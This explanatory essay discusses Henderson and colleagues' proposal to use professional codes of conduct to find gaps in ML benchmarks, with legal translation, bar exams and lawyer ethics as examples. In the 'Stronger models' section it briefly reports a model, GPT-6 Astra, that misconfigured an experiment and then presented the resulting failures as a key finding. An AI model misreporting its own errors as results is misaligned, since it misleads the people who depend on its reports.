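# "Rethinking Machine Learning Benchmarks in the Context of Professional Codes of Conduct" by Peter Henderson and co-authors

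## Why passing a licensing exam is not enough

*Rethinking Machine Learning Benchmarks in the Context of Professional Codes of Conduct*, by Peter Henderson, Jieru Hu, Mona Diab and Joelle Pineau, proposes that the codes of conduct binding professionals can guide researchers to what tests of machine learning models leave out. It applies the idea to one example, machine translation in legal settings. The paper appeared on pages 109 to 120 of the proceedings of the third ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law, held in Boston on March 12 and 13, 2024. According to a speaker's biography from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Henderson studied for a law degree and a computer science doctorate together at Stanford, after a master's at McGill under David Meger and Pineau.

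A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2024), in *Building GenAI Benchmarks*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers assemble a dataset of inputs, each paired with a desired output, run the inputs through the model and compare its outputs with the desired ones. They then summarize the comparison as a number. When the answers fall into fixed categories, that number is commonly accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds to the definition a public leaderboard that ranks models by score.

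A licensing exam is a test a person must pass to enter a profession. Many US states use the Uniform Bar Examination for lawyers, in which half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work. A professional code is the published set of rules that people in the profession must follow, often under threat of discipline. The code of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators, AUSIT (2024), exists "to regulate the professional conduct of members". Such codes can be quite specific. One clause in the American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics Commentary* (2020) requires translators to keep clients' information confidential, and the commentary extends this duty to the fact that a translation took place, even when the text is already public.

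Henderson and colleagues observe that people have often built benchmarks by imitating professional licensing exams, or by using the real ones, and have scored models mainly on accuracy. But a person who passes the exam must then follow the profession's code of conduct, which often covers situations that require care. An exam score is weak evidence of how a model would handle those situations, so a model can excel on the exam and still act, in a critical case, in a way the profession's rules treat as unacceptable. Because codes already describe many of these cases, researchers can use them to identify missing tests.

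A benchmark that compares a model's translation with a reference translation will detect a wrong word, but it has no item that tests whether the model would break the translators' confidentiality clause, for example by telling a later user whose contract it had translated.

Accuracy also weights every item equally, so mistranslating a greeting lowers the score as much as mistranslating a plea. Declining to answer counts as an error, so a guess can never lower the score. Among other refinements for translation, Henderson and colleagues suggest requiring a measure of uncertainty so that a model opts out when it is unsure.

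Benchmarks look like exams because multiple choice is cheap to mark. Free-text legal answers need expert graders, and Guha and colleagues note that lawyers can charge upwards of $1,000 an hour. Older automatic measures of text quality often fail to match human judgment. Language models (AI systems trained on text that produce text in reply to a request) can do the grading instead, but they tend to favor longer answers and answers from their own base model. Most legal benchmarks are therefore multiple-choice or classification tasks. Testing conduct will involve the same grading costs, because conduct shows in what a model writes and does and seldom in its multiple-choice answers.

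### GPT-4 and the bar exam

On March 14, 2023, OpenAI launched the language model GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported a combined score of 297 out of 400, above Arizona's high pass mark of 273. People then speculated about whether lawyers would become obsolete.

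Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, challenged the percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. A score near 300 reaches the 90th percentile on a chart from the February 2019 sitting of the Illinois bar exam. But most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than July test-takers. On a July chart, GPT-4's score lands at about the 68th percentile. Martínez estimated that it would be at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test-takers and about the 48th among those who passed (45th in the paper's own table). The researchers behind the original figure reject the lower estimate, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

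Martínez has the stronger argument about the February chart, because a comparison group made up largely of people who have just failed makes any score look better. The estimates for first-time takers and for those who passed are less certain, because they assume that scores follow a normal distribution.

Henderson and his co-authors argue that even a high exam score leaves something out, so whether GPT-4 ranked at the 90th percentile or the 48th doesn't settle whether they are right. The difference between its scores on the two halves of the exam is more relevant to their argument. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 ranked at about the 69th percentile on the multiple-choice half and about the 15th on the written half, which is the part most like a lawyer's daily work. Martínez also found problems in the grading of the written half that put even that score in doubt.

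### The exam on legal ethics

American lawyers also take an exam on conduct, the Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination, which all but two US jurisdictions require. If benchmarks neglect professional rules, a defender of exams could suggest copying that exam too.

In November 2023, the legal news site LawNext reported that researchers at LegalOn Technologies, led by Gabor Melli, had tested four language models on 500 simulated legal ethics exam questions. Dru Stevenson, a law professor who teaches legal ethics in Houston, wrote the questions in the format and style of the current exam. GPT-4 answered 74% correctly, an estimated 6% better than the average human candidate, and Anthropic's Claude 2 answered 67% correctly. The pass mark varies by jurisdiction from roughly 56% to 64%, so both models would have passed everywhere. GPT-3.5, at 49%, and Google's PaLM 2 Bison, at 42%, would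 have failed everywhere.

Even this exam doesn't close the gap, because it measures knowledge of the rules. The candidate reads a short story about a lawyer and picks the option that correctly states what the rules allow. The candidate knows the question is about ethics, has no client pressing for the wrong answer, and has no other job to finish at the same time. A model that correctly answers an exam question about conflicting clients may still draft a settlement without raising the conflict when a user mentions, halfway through the request, that the same office is advising the other side. LegalOn's US chief executive, Daniel Lewis, rightly kept the company's claim narrow, saying, "We are not suggesting that AI knows right from wrong".

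GPT-4 did particularly well on exam questions about conflicts of interest, but in *TenetBench* (2026), a test of conduct based on Russian professional codes, models conformed least to the rules on conflicts of interest and procedure. The two results come from different models and different codes, three years apart, so they cannot show that one model knows a rule and breaks it. They do give reason to doubt that an exam score can stand in for a test of conduct.

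The ethics exam is still useful as a benchmark, because a model that does not know a rule will follow it only by luck. The failing scores of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were informative for that reason. Passing is necessary, or nearly necessary, for following the rules, but developers and headline writers can easily mistake it for sufficient.

### Construct validity

The general problem is one of construct validity, social scientists' term for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. A month before the Boston symposium, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) applied the idea to the bar exam in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*. Henderson co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent sources, but *Promises and pitfalls* explains the reasoning about exams in more detail.

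A bar exam is meant to measure something like readiness to serve clients well. No exam observes that directly, and as Kapoor and colleagues write, "it is not a lawyer's job to answer bar exam questions all day". The exam samples some skills, on the assumption that a person who has them can also handle the wider range of tasks the job involves. Critics of the bar exam have long complained that this assumption is shaky even for people, because the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skill. The assumption is shakier still for language models, because recalling subject matter is what they are good at.

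Henderson and co-authors treat contamination as a separate problem. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data, so the model can recall a solution instead of working one out. Their example is GPT-4's performance on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model's training data ended in September 2021, and it could solve most Codeforces problems from before that date but failed on later ones. In a test they cite, which used the easiest problems, it solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none out of ten from recent contests. Whether contamination also inflated the bar exam score is unknown, because OpenAI has not published the training data. A sharp drop in performance at the cutoff date is strong evidence of contamination, but the lack of a drop is only weak evidence against it, since a developer may have trained the model on later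 questions too.

New questions can fix contamination, at least until they leak, but they don't improve construct validity. A bar exam that no model had seen would still measure recall of legal doctrine, and it wouldn't test how a model handles a client's confidential information.

To address that fault, Kapoor and colleagues recommend involving legal experts in designing and running evaluations. They point to LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks that lawyers and AI researchers built together (Henderson was one of its many authors), and they expect even more from studies of lawyers using these tools in their daily work. At the time they knew of no such study in law, though medicine had several. The proposal about professional codes fits this recommendation because experts are expensive, and a code already records their judgment about which situations go wrong and what a competent person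 does in them.

Benchmarks based on professional codes share part of the problem with licensing exams. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when the candidate is a machine, and professional codes were also designed for humans, to guard against human failures. A translator's code has no reason to forbid giving a different answer because the client reordered the examples in a request, yet reordering examples can change a language model's performance by double-digit percentage points. A benchmark drawn only from codes would miss that kind of failure. Henderson and colleagues claim only that the codes can offer guidance on potential gaps in testing.

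### Stronger models

The models in these exam studies date from 2023 or earlier, and some of the criticism of them is out of date. Kapoor and his co-authors doubted that language models reason in any depth, but they were describing the systems of the day, and the doubt may not hold for better ones. The point about what an exam measures applies to any model that takes it. If anything, it matters more once every leading model passes, because the exam no longer distinguishes between them and they can be compared only on what it leaves out.

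Recent evidence from the research group Epoch AI bears on a narrower question, whether benchmark scores track performance on real work. In October 2026, its staff gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each output was graded on the rubric that would be used for a human employee's work, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average, 65%, although GPT-6 Astra scored higher on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

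Newer models also fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

This concerns the quality of work rather than ethics. A cluttered chart, one of the failures in the October round, does not breach any professional code. In the incident closest to a breach, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models. If a human researcher did this, it would raise questions about their care before their honesty.

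Gaps in quality also tend to close. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Conduct may not improve in the same way. A more capable model will know the rules better and be better able to follow them, but it will also be better at carrying out a client's improper request, and neither the bar exam nor the ethics exam includes such a request.

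## The case study of machine translation in legal settings

*Rethinking Machine Learning Benchmarks in the Context of Professional Codes of Conduct* includes a case study that compares professional rules with how people test and deploy machine translation (translation by software without a human translator) in legal settings. Henderson and colleagues identify several areas where standard benchmarks and deployments don't assess a key requirement of the rules. They suggest refinements that would bring benchmarks and deployments closer to the rules, including an opt-out for uncertain translations.

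People were already using translation software in legal matters by 2021, when *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* reported that some courts had deemed it too unreliable to use as evidence while others relied on it. In *Vasquez v. United States*, a 2019 case in Texas, counsel used Google Translate to argue that the previous attorney, a native speaker, had mistranslated a plea deal. Police officers in the United States have also used Google Translate to ask Spanish-speaking drivers for consent to search their vehicles. In two such cases, the officers found illegal substances and brought charges, and the drivers challenged the consent and moved to suppress the evidence. One court granted the motion and the other dismissed it.

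### The duties of a court interpreter

Professional interpreters work under written rules, and the US model code for court interpreters is a convenient set to compare with translation benchmarks. Hewitt's *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary* sets out ten canons for state courts to adopt. Judges, lawyers, court administrators and certified interpreters advised on the drafting.

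Canon 1 requires a complete and accurate rendering and forbids the interpreter to alter, omit or add anything. According to the commentary, interpreters should render every statement, even an obscene, rambling or incoherent one, and leave a witness's apparent misstatements as they are. They must also preserve the speaker's style and register. Literal translation is wrong where it distorts the meaning, and when a term has no direct equivalent, the interpreter should ask the court's permission to explain the problem. Interpreters who discover their own mistake during the proceeding must correct it.

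Canon 8 requires interpreters to assess "at all times" whether they can do the job, and to tell the judicial authority immediately if they have any reservation. The reason may be a noisy courtroom, a witness who talks too fast, or the interpreter's own fatigue. If an expert witness unexpectedly uses technical vocabulary, the interpreter should ask for a short recess to study it. The commentary says that interpreters "should feel no compunction" about admitting that they can't perform competently. Canon 7 limits interpreters to interpreting, but its commentary lets them speak for themselves to ask a witness to repeat something or to seek direction when they don't understand a word.

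Having a code of conduct doesn't guarantee good interpreting. Open Forum's *Lost in translation* (2026) describes a trial in the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, in which more than 200 interpretation errors emerged with no AI involved. The trial continued only after a second interpreter had carried out a review and the transcripts had been reworked. A fair test of translation software would therefore compare it with how interpreters actually perform.

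### What a translation score measures

BLEU, a long-established automatic score, compares a system's output with a reference translation, usually one that a professional wrote. It takes the proportion of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. With those four proportions written as p₁ to p₄, the score is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

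where B is a penalty for short output. B equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference in words and c is the length of the output.

Suppose the reference translation is "The defendant did not sign the agreement on Monday". One system produces "The defendant did sign the agreement on Monday", which scores about 61 out of 100 on BLEU because all its words occur in the reference, mostly in the same order. Another produces "On Monday the accused did not sign the contract", which is a fair translation but scores about 37. Dropping the "not" reverses the testimony and plainly breaches Canon 1, yet it lowers the score less than using different words and a different word order. BLEU works better as an average over a whole test set, where the quirks of single sentences partly cancel out, but the interpreter's duty applies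 to each sentence.

Newer metrics use neural networks to compare meaning and should catch many reversals of this kind, but they can still miss changes that matter in law. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) used four fairly small language models to translate 360 short English texts, each about a single person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers then counted the people in each translation, and the correct count was always one.

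EuroLLM 22B had the highest average quality score in all three languages, on a metric that needs no reference translation, but its translations gave the correct count only 77% to 81% of the time. Gemma 3 12B had slightly lower quality scores but gave the correct count 87% to 89% of the time. A common error was a pronoun that changed gender partway through, so that one architect seemed to be two people. Mohammed and colleagues cite news reports of a similar problem in rejected asylum applications, where software had turned "I" into "we".

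Translation metrics measure part of what Canon 1 requires. They usually penalize omissions, additions and changes of meaning, though seldom in proportion to the harm. They don't measure anything Canon 8 requires, because they only compare the output with a reference or the source text. If the system guesses at a phrase it couldn't make out, the guess is scored like any other output. The benchmark also doesn't test the duty to correct one's own errors, because it scores each output once and gives the system no chance to revise it.

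### Letting the model opt out

Henderson and colleagues propose a refinement that would add something close to Canon 8. Abstention means that a model declines to answer, or passes the case to a person, when its uncertainty is too high. Coverage is the share of cases the model still answers.

Suppose a model translates 1,000 sentences and gets 50 wrong. A second version produces the same translations but flags and withholds the 100 with the lowest confidence, 35 of which are wrong.

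| | Translates everything | Opts out when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences delivered | 1,000 | 900 |
| Wrong sentences delivered | 50 | 15 |
| Coverage | 100% | 90% |
| Errors among delivered sentences | 5% | about 1.7% |
| Plain accuracy over all 1,000 | 95% | 88.5% |

The version that opts out delivers less than a third as many mistakes, but its accuracy falls by 6.5 points, entirely because it withholds 65 correct sentences. Withholding 35 mistakes doesn't raise its accuracy, because plain accuracy counts them as failures either way. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put the safer version lower, and a developer who wanted a higher rank would remove the flags.

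One remedy is to report coverage alongside the error rate among delivered sentences. Another is to penalize mistakes. Suppose a correct sentence earns one point, a flagged sentence earns nothing and a wrong one loses *k* points. The version that translates everything scores 950 − 50*k*, and the version that opts out scores 885 − 15*k*. Opting out scores higher once *k* exceeds 65/35, or about 1.9. In a hearing, where a wrong sentence can end up in the record as testimony, a penalty of two points per mistake seems low, if anything.

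This works only if the model is unsure about the sentences it gets wrong. If it had flagged 100 sentences at random, about 5 of them would have been wrong, leaving 45 errors in the other 900. The error rate would still be 5%, but users would have lost a tenth of the text.

The evidence on whether uncertainty tracks error is mixed. In *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues describe a study of physicians who used quality estimation, software that predicts how good a translation is without a reference. The software generally improved the physicians' reliance on machine translation but failed to detect the most clinically severe errors. If the same held in court, the 15 mistakes that got through in the example could include the worst of the 50, and the 1.7% error rate would not show it. The person-counting results are a further warning,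 since the quality score in that experiment was also a quality estimate. But those results compare one model with another, so they don't show how well such an estimate would separate a single model's good sentences from its bad ones.

Somebody also has to deal with the flagged sentences. If a translator gets all 100 right, the final text has 985 correct sentences out of 1,000, but the translator will have checked 65 that were already correct. If no translator is available, the reader gets a document with a tenth of its sentences missing, which also breaches the duty to omit nothing. Canon 8 depends on there being a judge to report to. A person alone with a phone and a letter from the court has no such judge, and may well paste the missing sentences into another app that always gives a translation.

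### Recent tests of legal translation

*SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent benchmark for legal translation, gives models no way to opt out. It contains more than 180,000 pairs of matching texts from Swiss laws, press releases and headnotes (official summaries of landmark court decisions) in German, French and Italian, with some of the laws also in Romansh and English. None of its automatic metrics, which include BLEU and several neural ones, rewards a model for flagging a doubtful passage.

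The study's human grading comes closer to Canon 1. Experts with Swiss law degrees, all of them co-authors, scored translations only for completeness and accuracy. Each translation started with ten points and lost two for omitting or mistranslating an important legal term, and four for a critical error such as naming the wrong law. The list of deductions has no entry for added material. Two experts scored each translation independently, but the sample was small, and the paper gives its size as 200 translations in one passage and 400 in another.

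On a 100-point scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 94.6 for laws and 89.2 for headnotes, ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 89.9 and 84.3. Both models are from 2024, and current ones probably do better. But it is hard to tell from a high average whether a model meets the interpreters' code. If a quarter of the translations each dropped one important legal term and the rest were perfect, the average would still be 95.

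Niklaus and colleagues also checked how well automatic scores agree with the experts, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. METEOR, a word-matching metric like BLEU, reached only 0.16, and the neural metric XCOMET reached 0.48. A pair of model judges (language models that grade the answers of other models) using the experts' deduction rules did best, at 0.53. Even that agreement is loose, though the experts themselves agreed only moderately with one another.

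In another study, published in 2026, 27 professional translators worked on government legal documents, from English into Spanish. They translated from scratch, corrected machine drafts, and graded quality with a scheme that records types of error, while software logged their keystrokes. GPT-4 achieved higher overall quality than DeepL and Google Translate. Correcting a machine draft took significantly less time than translating from scratch, and overall quality was similar.

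That is encouraging for the human part of the abstention proposal, because it suggests that a professional can correct machine output without a loss of quality. But the translators were correcting whole drafts, so the study doesn't show whether they could safely review only the sentences a model had flagged. Its quality grades are relevant to accuracy and completeness, but not to the duty to report impediments.

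Both studies used written documents, but many of the impediments in Canon 8 arise in speech. In an experiment at the University of Warsaw in June 2025, machine interpreting was still far from human-like. Its major errors included misheard words, overly literal translations and failures of contextual memory.

Cristina Llop, a legal expert, reviewed live translations between legal service providers' staff and the people they were helping. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI, Machine Translation, and Access to Justice* summarizes her findings from a webinar in February 2025. "Warrant" often came out as "court order", and "trial" as "test". The Spanish "me maltrata", which doesn't specify who is doing the mistreating, became "he mistreats me", a serious matter in a domestic violence case. Some legal institutions added glossaries to the software, which fixed some terms and broke others. One glossary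 entry made the software translate "address" as "mailing address", even when a clerk asked, "What issue do you want to address?"

Llop also found what the Stanford Legal Design Lab calls "parallel conversations", in which both sides believed they were communicating, but the staff missed key facts and the users didn't realize it. This is the evidence most relevant to the duty to report impediments, because a human interpreter who noticed the misunderstanding could have stopped and said so, as Canon 7 allows. The review is qualitative and gives no error rates, so it can't show how often this happens. Current language models are also less likely to confuse a trial with a test, but fewer mistakes could make the remaining ones harder to spot, since users who rarely see an error have less reason to check.

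Legal practitioners don't seem inclined to check machine translations now. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) cites a survey of Polish legal practitioners who highly trusted generic machine translation and showed little awareness of its risks. Carpuat and colleagues report that awkward wording lowers people's trust more than errors of meaning do, even though errors of meaning can mislead them more. A warning from the model would be most useful when a sentence is fluent but wrong, because the wording would not make the reader suspicious.

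### Deciding by topic

Courts can decide in advance where not to use machine translation, without waiting for models that know when to opt out. In *Machine Translation*, Spulak (2025) advises US state courts on behalf of the National Center for State Courts that they should never use it for courtroom interactions or to convey legal or procedural information. They may use it for brief, simple exchanges elsewhere in the building, and for drafts that a professional legal translator then reviews. Spulak also recommends that users give informed consent to machine translation in person and have a grievance procedure if it goes wrong.

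The advice covered a technology that most courts were not yet using. Of eleven state language access managers who answered a survey, only one reported any use of machine translation, for captions in English.

A rule based on topic is easy to state and doesn't rely on a model's estimate of its own uncertainty, but it can be too blunt, since it rules out sentences that the software would translate well. Conversations also change topic. A visitor may ask "Where is the bathroom?", which is safe enough, and then "Where can I file court paperwork?", which is close to legal information. Spulak therefore wants courts to set criteria for when an exchange has become complex, and to train staff to recognize the shift.

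This gives the duty to report impediments to a clerk, who can notice that the subject has changed but usually can't read the translation. The guidance describes one court's pilot in which the software routinely translated "court" as various kinds of sports court. Visitors were confused, and the staff couldn't work out why because they didn't speak the target language.

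## Confidentiality, conflicts of interest and who answers for a breach

An interpreter can translate every word correctly and still breach the code by repeating what was said to the wrong person or by having a stake in the case. Lawyers have similar duties to keep their clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Henderson and colleagues mention neither duty in their abstract, so the tests that follow illustrate their idea but are not their proposals.

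### What the codes require

Canon 5 of Hewitt's model code for US court interpreters protects all privileged and other confidential information, especially what passes between a lawyer and a client. Under the commentary's one exception, an interpreter who learns of imminent harm to someone, or of a crime in progress during the proceedings, should immediately tell a judicial authority not involved in the case and ask for advice. Canon 6 forbids interpreters from commenting publicly on a case, even when the information isn't confidential.

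Canon 3 requires interpreters to be impartial and to disclose any real or perceived conflict of interest. They serve the court, even when one of the parties pays them. They should not serve if they are related to a party, have a financial interest in the case, or have helped a law enforcement agency prepare it. Their pay must not depend on the outcome.

Most US jurisdictions have adopted some version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct for lawyers. Rule 1.6 forbids a lawyer to reveal information relating to a client's representation, whether or not it is secret, unless the client gives informed consent or the work implies permission, as when a lawyer states facts in a court filing. The few other exceptions include disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. Lawyers must also make reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure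 and unauthorized access.

Under Rule 1.7, a lawyer has a conflict if representing one client would be directly adverse to another. A conflict also exists if there is a significant risk that duties to someone else, or the lawyer's own interests, will materially limit the work for a client. The lawyer may still go ahead if four conditions hold:

- The lawyer reasonably believes that he or she can represent every affected client competently and diligently.
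- The law doesn't prohibit the representation.
- The clients aren't making claims against each other in the same proceeding.
- Each client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

A test has to specify the model's role, because a lawyer must take the client's side and an interpreter must not take anyone's. A model that suggests more persuasive wording for a client's statement is useful to a lawyer, but doing so while interpreting would breach Canon 3.

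### Two breaches a model could assist

Suppose a law firm gives all its lawyers an AI assistant that searches the firm's files and remembers earlier conversations. One lawyer enters a memo recording that her client, a parts supplier, would pay $200,000 to settle a dispute. A week later, a colleague asks the assistant for a report on parts suppliers for a different client, and the draft includes the $200,000 figure. If he sends the draft without noticing the figure, the firm has breached Rule 1.6.

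The model could also use the figure without repeating it, for example by rating the supplier a poor credit risk. The Model Rules separately forbid using a client's information to that client's disadvantage. Searching the report for "$200,000" would miss this breach. A better test would be to request the report many times each with and without the memo in the files, then compare the ratings.

A conflict of interest can arise when a driver and her passenger are hurt in a collision and hire the same lawyer to claim against the other motorist. Suppose the lawyer asks a model to draft a settlement in which everyone involved gives up all claims arising from the accident. If the driver was speeding, the passenger may also have a claim against her, which the settlement would end. A model that drafts the document without mentioning this conflict helps the lawyer breach Rule 1.7.

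Refusing outright would also be a mistake, since the clients may be able to consent. The model should point out the passenger's possible claim and ask whether both clients have consented in writing. A fair test would include a second version of the request with valid written consents in the file, and there the model should simply write the draft.

### What the text can reveal

A benchmark could include both of these breaches because they affect what the model writes. Other breaches happen outside the model's text.

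| Possible breach | Where to look for it |
|---|---|
| The model gives one client's facts to another | The model's text, after planting a fact |
| The model drafts a settlement and ignores a conflict | The model's text |
| The vendor keeps client files longer than agreed | Contracts and storage records |
| The vendor's staff read client files | Access logs |
| The vendor also serves the opposing side without separating the two customers' data | Customer lists and access controls |

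Even the first row depends partly on the deployment. If a firm turns off the assistant's memory and separates its clients' files, the same model will pass because it never sees the planted fact. That result reflects the firm's setup, so another firm can't rely on it.

A firm could test its own setup by planting an invented fact in one client's file and trying to extract it while working for another client. Suppose 300 varied attempts produce no leak. If the true leak rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the rate is probably below 1%. But at a rate just below 1%, a firm that made 1,000 similar requests a month would still average nearly ten leaks a month.

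Conflicts of interest on the vendor's side are harder to define. An interpreter who helped the police prepare a criminal case should not interpret at the trial, but it isn't obvious that the same rule should apply to translation software the police used in their interviews. An interpreter may come to share the detectives' view of the case after weeks of working with them, whereas a model that stores nothing between sessions can't carry such a view into court. But the company that sells the software may want to keep its police contract. A court would have to ask about that before buying the software, because it wouldn't show up in a transcript.

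### The objection that codes bind people

Gellis (2026), in *ai ethics*, notes that lawyers who break their professional code risk losing their licenses. A model has no license and can't give a client an undertaking or pay compensation. If it "breaches" Rule 1.6, no disciplinary panel can suspend it. On this view, a benchmark that scores models against a code applies the rules to something they were never meant to govern.

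That is right about the model, but the rules also cover the lawyer who uses it. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which the ABA's commentary extends to keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Rule 5.3 requires lawyers who supervise nonlawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the nonlawyers' conduct is compatible with the lawyers' own professional obligations. Bar associations and legal scholars now apply the same duty to AI tools. To fulfill it, a lawyer needs to know whether a tool tends to do things that would breach the rules if a lawyer did them, and a benchmark based on the code could help the lawyer find out.

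Rule 5.3 requires only reasonable efforts, however, and holds lawyers responsible for a particular breach mainly if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. If a careful lawyer chooses a well-tested tool and it still leaks confidential information, there may be nobody to discipline. Better benchmarks would make such leaks rarer, and a lawyer who ignored them would find it harder to claim reasonable efforts.

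The interpreters' code provides an even broader answer to the objection, because it binds "all persons, agencies and organizations" that administer, supervise the use of, or deliver interpreting services to the courts. On a plain reading, this covers a court administrator who installs translation software, and perhaps the company that supplies it.

Hlavac (2025) notes in the *AUSIT Position Statement* that human translators and interpreters in Australia are accountable for their work and liable for their errors. Clients therefore need to know how far anyone is accountable for an AI tool. Where that is unclear, most Australian government agencies consider the risk unacceptable.

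### The bar's guidance on AI

In July 2024, the American Bar Association applied the Model Rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. If a tool learns from what users enter, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case, and a standard line in the engagement letter isn't enough. The opinion also warns of leaks like the one in the supplier example, where one lawyer's input appears in a colleague's results and then reaches another client.

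State bars have continued to build on that opinion. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules*, issued in 2026, cites it and concludes that AI creates no new ethical duties. Lawyers remain fully responsible for their client work, whether or not they used AI. National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) reports that the guidance also covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

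The New York State Bar Association approved its 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* on October 31, 2026. The document includes separate guidelines on conflicts of interest, on supervising vendors and automated systems, and on AI systems with authority to act.

The Florida Bar has proposed firmer limits in a draft advisory opinion, Robert (2026) reported in December in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. Under the draft, AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Unlike a duty to supervise, this kind of ban doesn't depend on evidence about a particular tool, and neither does the advice to courts to rule out machine translation for certain topics.

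The guidance may become more uniform. A New York City Bar committee wants a national AI framework written into the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Until then, developers who base a benchmark on lawyers' rules would have to specify which state's version they used and its date.

### Advice without a lawyer

Many people ask a chatbot about the law with no lawyer supervising it. Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, asked 20 legal experts, 12 of them attorneys, how a general-purpose chatbot should respond. They held seven online workshops in August 2023, using 33 realistic questions drawn from a legal advice forum and from legal practice. Each workshop presented 20 of the questions, and each expert chose two to four. For each question, the expert picked from seven kinds of response, ranging from a content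 warning or a refusal to a recommended course of action, or wrote a different one.

Most experts preferred responses that gave relevant information without judging the user's case. Few chose responses that recommended actions, and none chose the content warning. In one of their examples, a chatbot may tell a user that driving under the influence is illegal in Washington State, but it should not judge whether falling asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car after drinking would count.

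Several experts were cautious partly because nobody is professionally accountable for a chatbot's advice. Lawyers are bound by a professional code and liable for negligence even when they make informal suggestions, whereas AI companies can rely on disclaimers or laws that protect intermediaries. One participant argued that uncontrolled advice from a model amounts to practicing law without a license.

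It is unclear how much the lack of accountability drove the experts' preference for limited help. Accountability was one of 25 factors that Cheong and colleagues identified, and others, such as accuracy and missing facts, also favored caution. Some of the caution may have come from unfamiliarity with AI, since experts who used it more were more open to detailed, tailored answers even though the lack of accountability was the same for everyone. The study was small and included no clients, and the experts had the chatbots of 2023 in mind. OpenAI funded the study through a grant program.

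The experts also discussed confidentiality at length. Conversations with a chatbot usually lack the legal protection that covers conversations with a lawyer, so a court can order the company to hand them over. A user who admits to a crime may be giving evidence to the prosecution. The experts' most discussed idea was for chatbots to ask follow-up questions, as lawyers do at a first meeting, but this would lead users to disclose more unprotected information. A benchmark can test whether the chatbot warns users of this risk before asking.

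The experts also thought that a model should not promote the company that made it. A tester could detect this conflict of interest from the model's text by asking for advice about a dispute with that company, then about the same dispute with a different one, and comparing the answers.

### Why lawyers lack evidence about their tools

A lawyer who does supervise the model will find the duty hard to meet without knowing how the tool performs. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on 202 questions. The tools gave false information, or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, between 17% and 33% of the time, even though the vendors had advertised that the tools avoided such errors. Current versions may do better.

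Their argument about lawyers' duties doesn't depend on those exact rates. To comply with Rules 1.1 and 5.3, and with guidance from the California and New York bars, lawyers need specific information about the risks and benefits of the tools they use. No legal AI company had provided it. Lawyers therefore had to either check every statement and citation by hand, which would use up much of the time the tool saved, or neglect their duties by relying on the tool without knowing its risks.

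A lawyer depends on evidence from someone else even more for confidentiality than for citations. She can check a citation by looking up the case, but she can't check for herself whether a vendor's staff have read her client's file.

*There is no free benchmark*, published by Guha, Zhang and colleagues in July 2026, examines why such evidence is scarce. One reason is the cost of expert grading, which rises because the correct answer can vary by county and change from year to year. The published figures are also hard to interpret. After Magesh and colleagues found a 33% error rate in one Thomson Reuters tool, the company said its own tests showed about 10%. The gap may come from differences in the questions, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how the company built its test.

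Each institution that could supply the evidence has a different weakness. Vendors have money and technical skill, but they have an interest in choosing tests that make their products look good. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but they compete with one another and gain an advantage by keeping their findings private. Academics are more independent, but they often lack access to the products. Lawyers' duty of confidentiality also keeps much of the realistic data from them, which makes it harder to test whether AI tools respect that duty. Bar associations and government bodies have a public mandate, but they generally lack the technical expertise.

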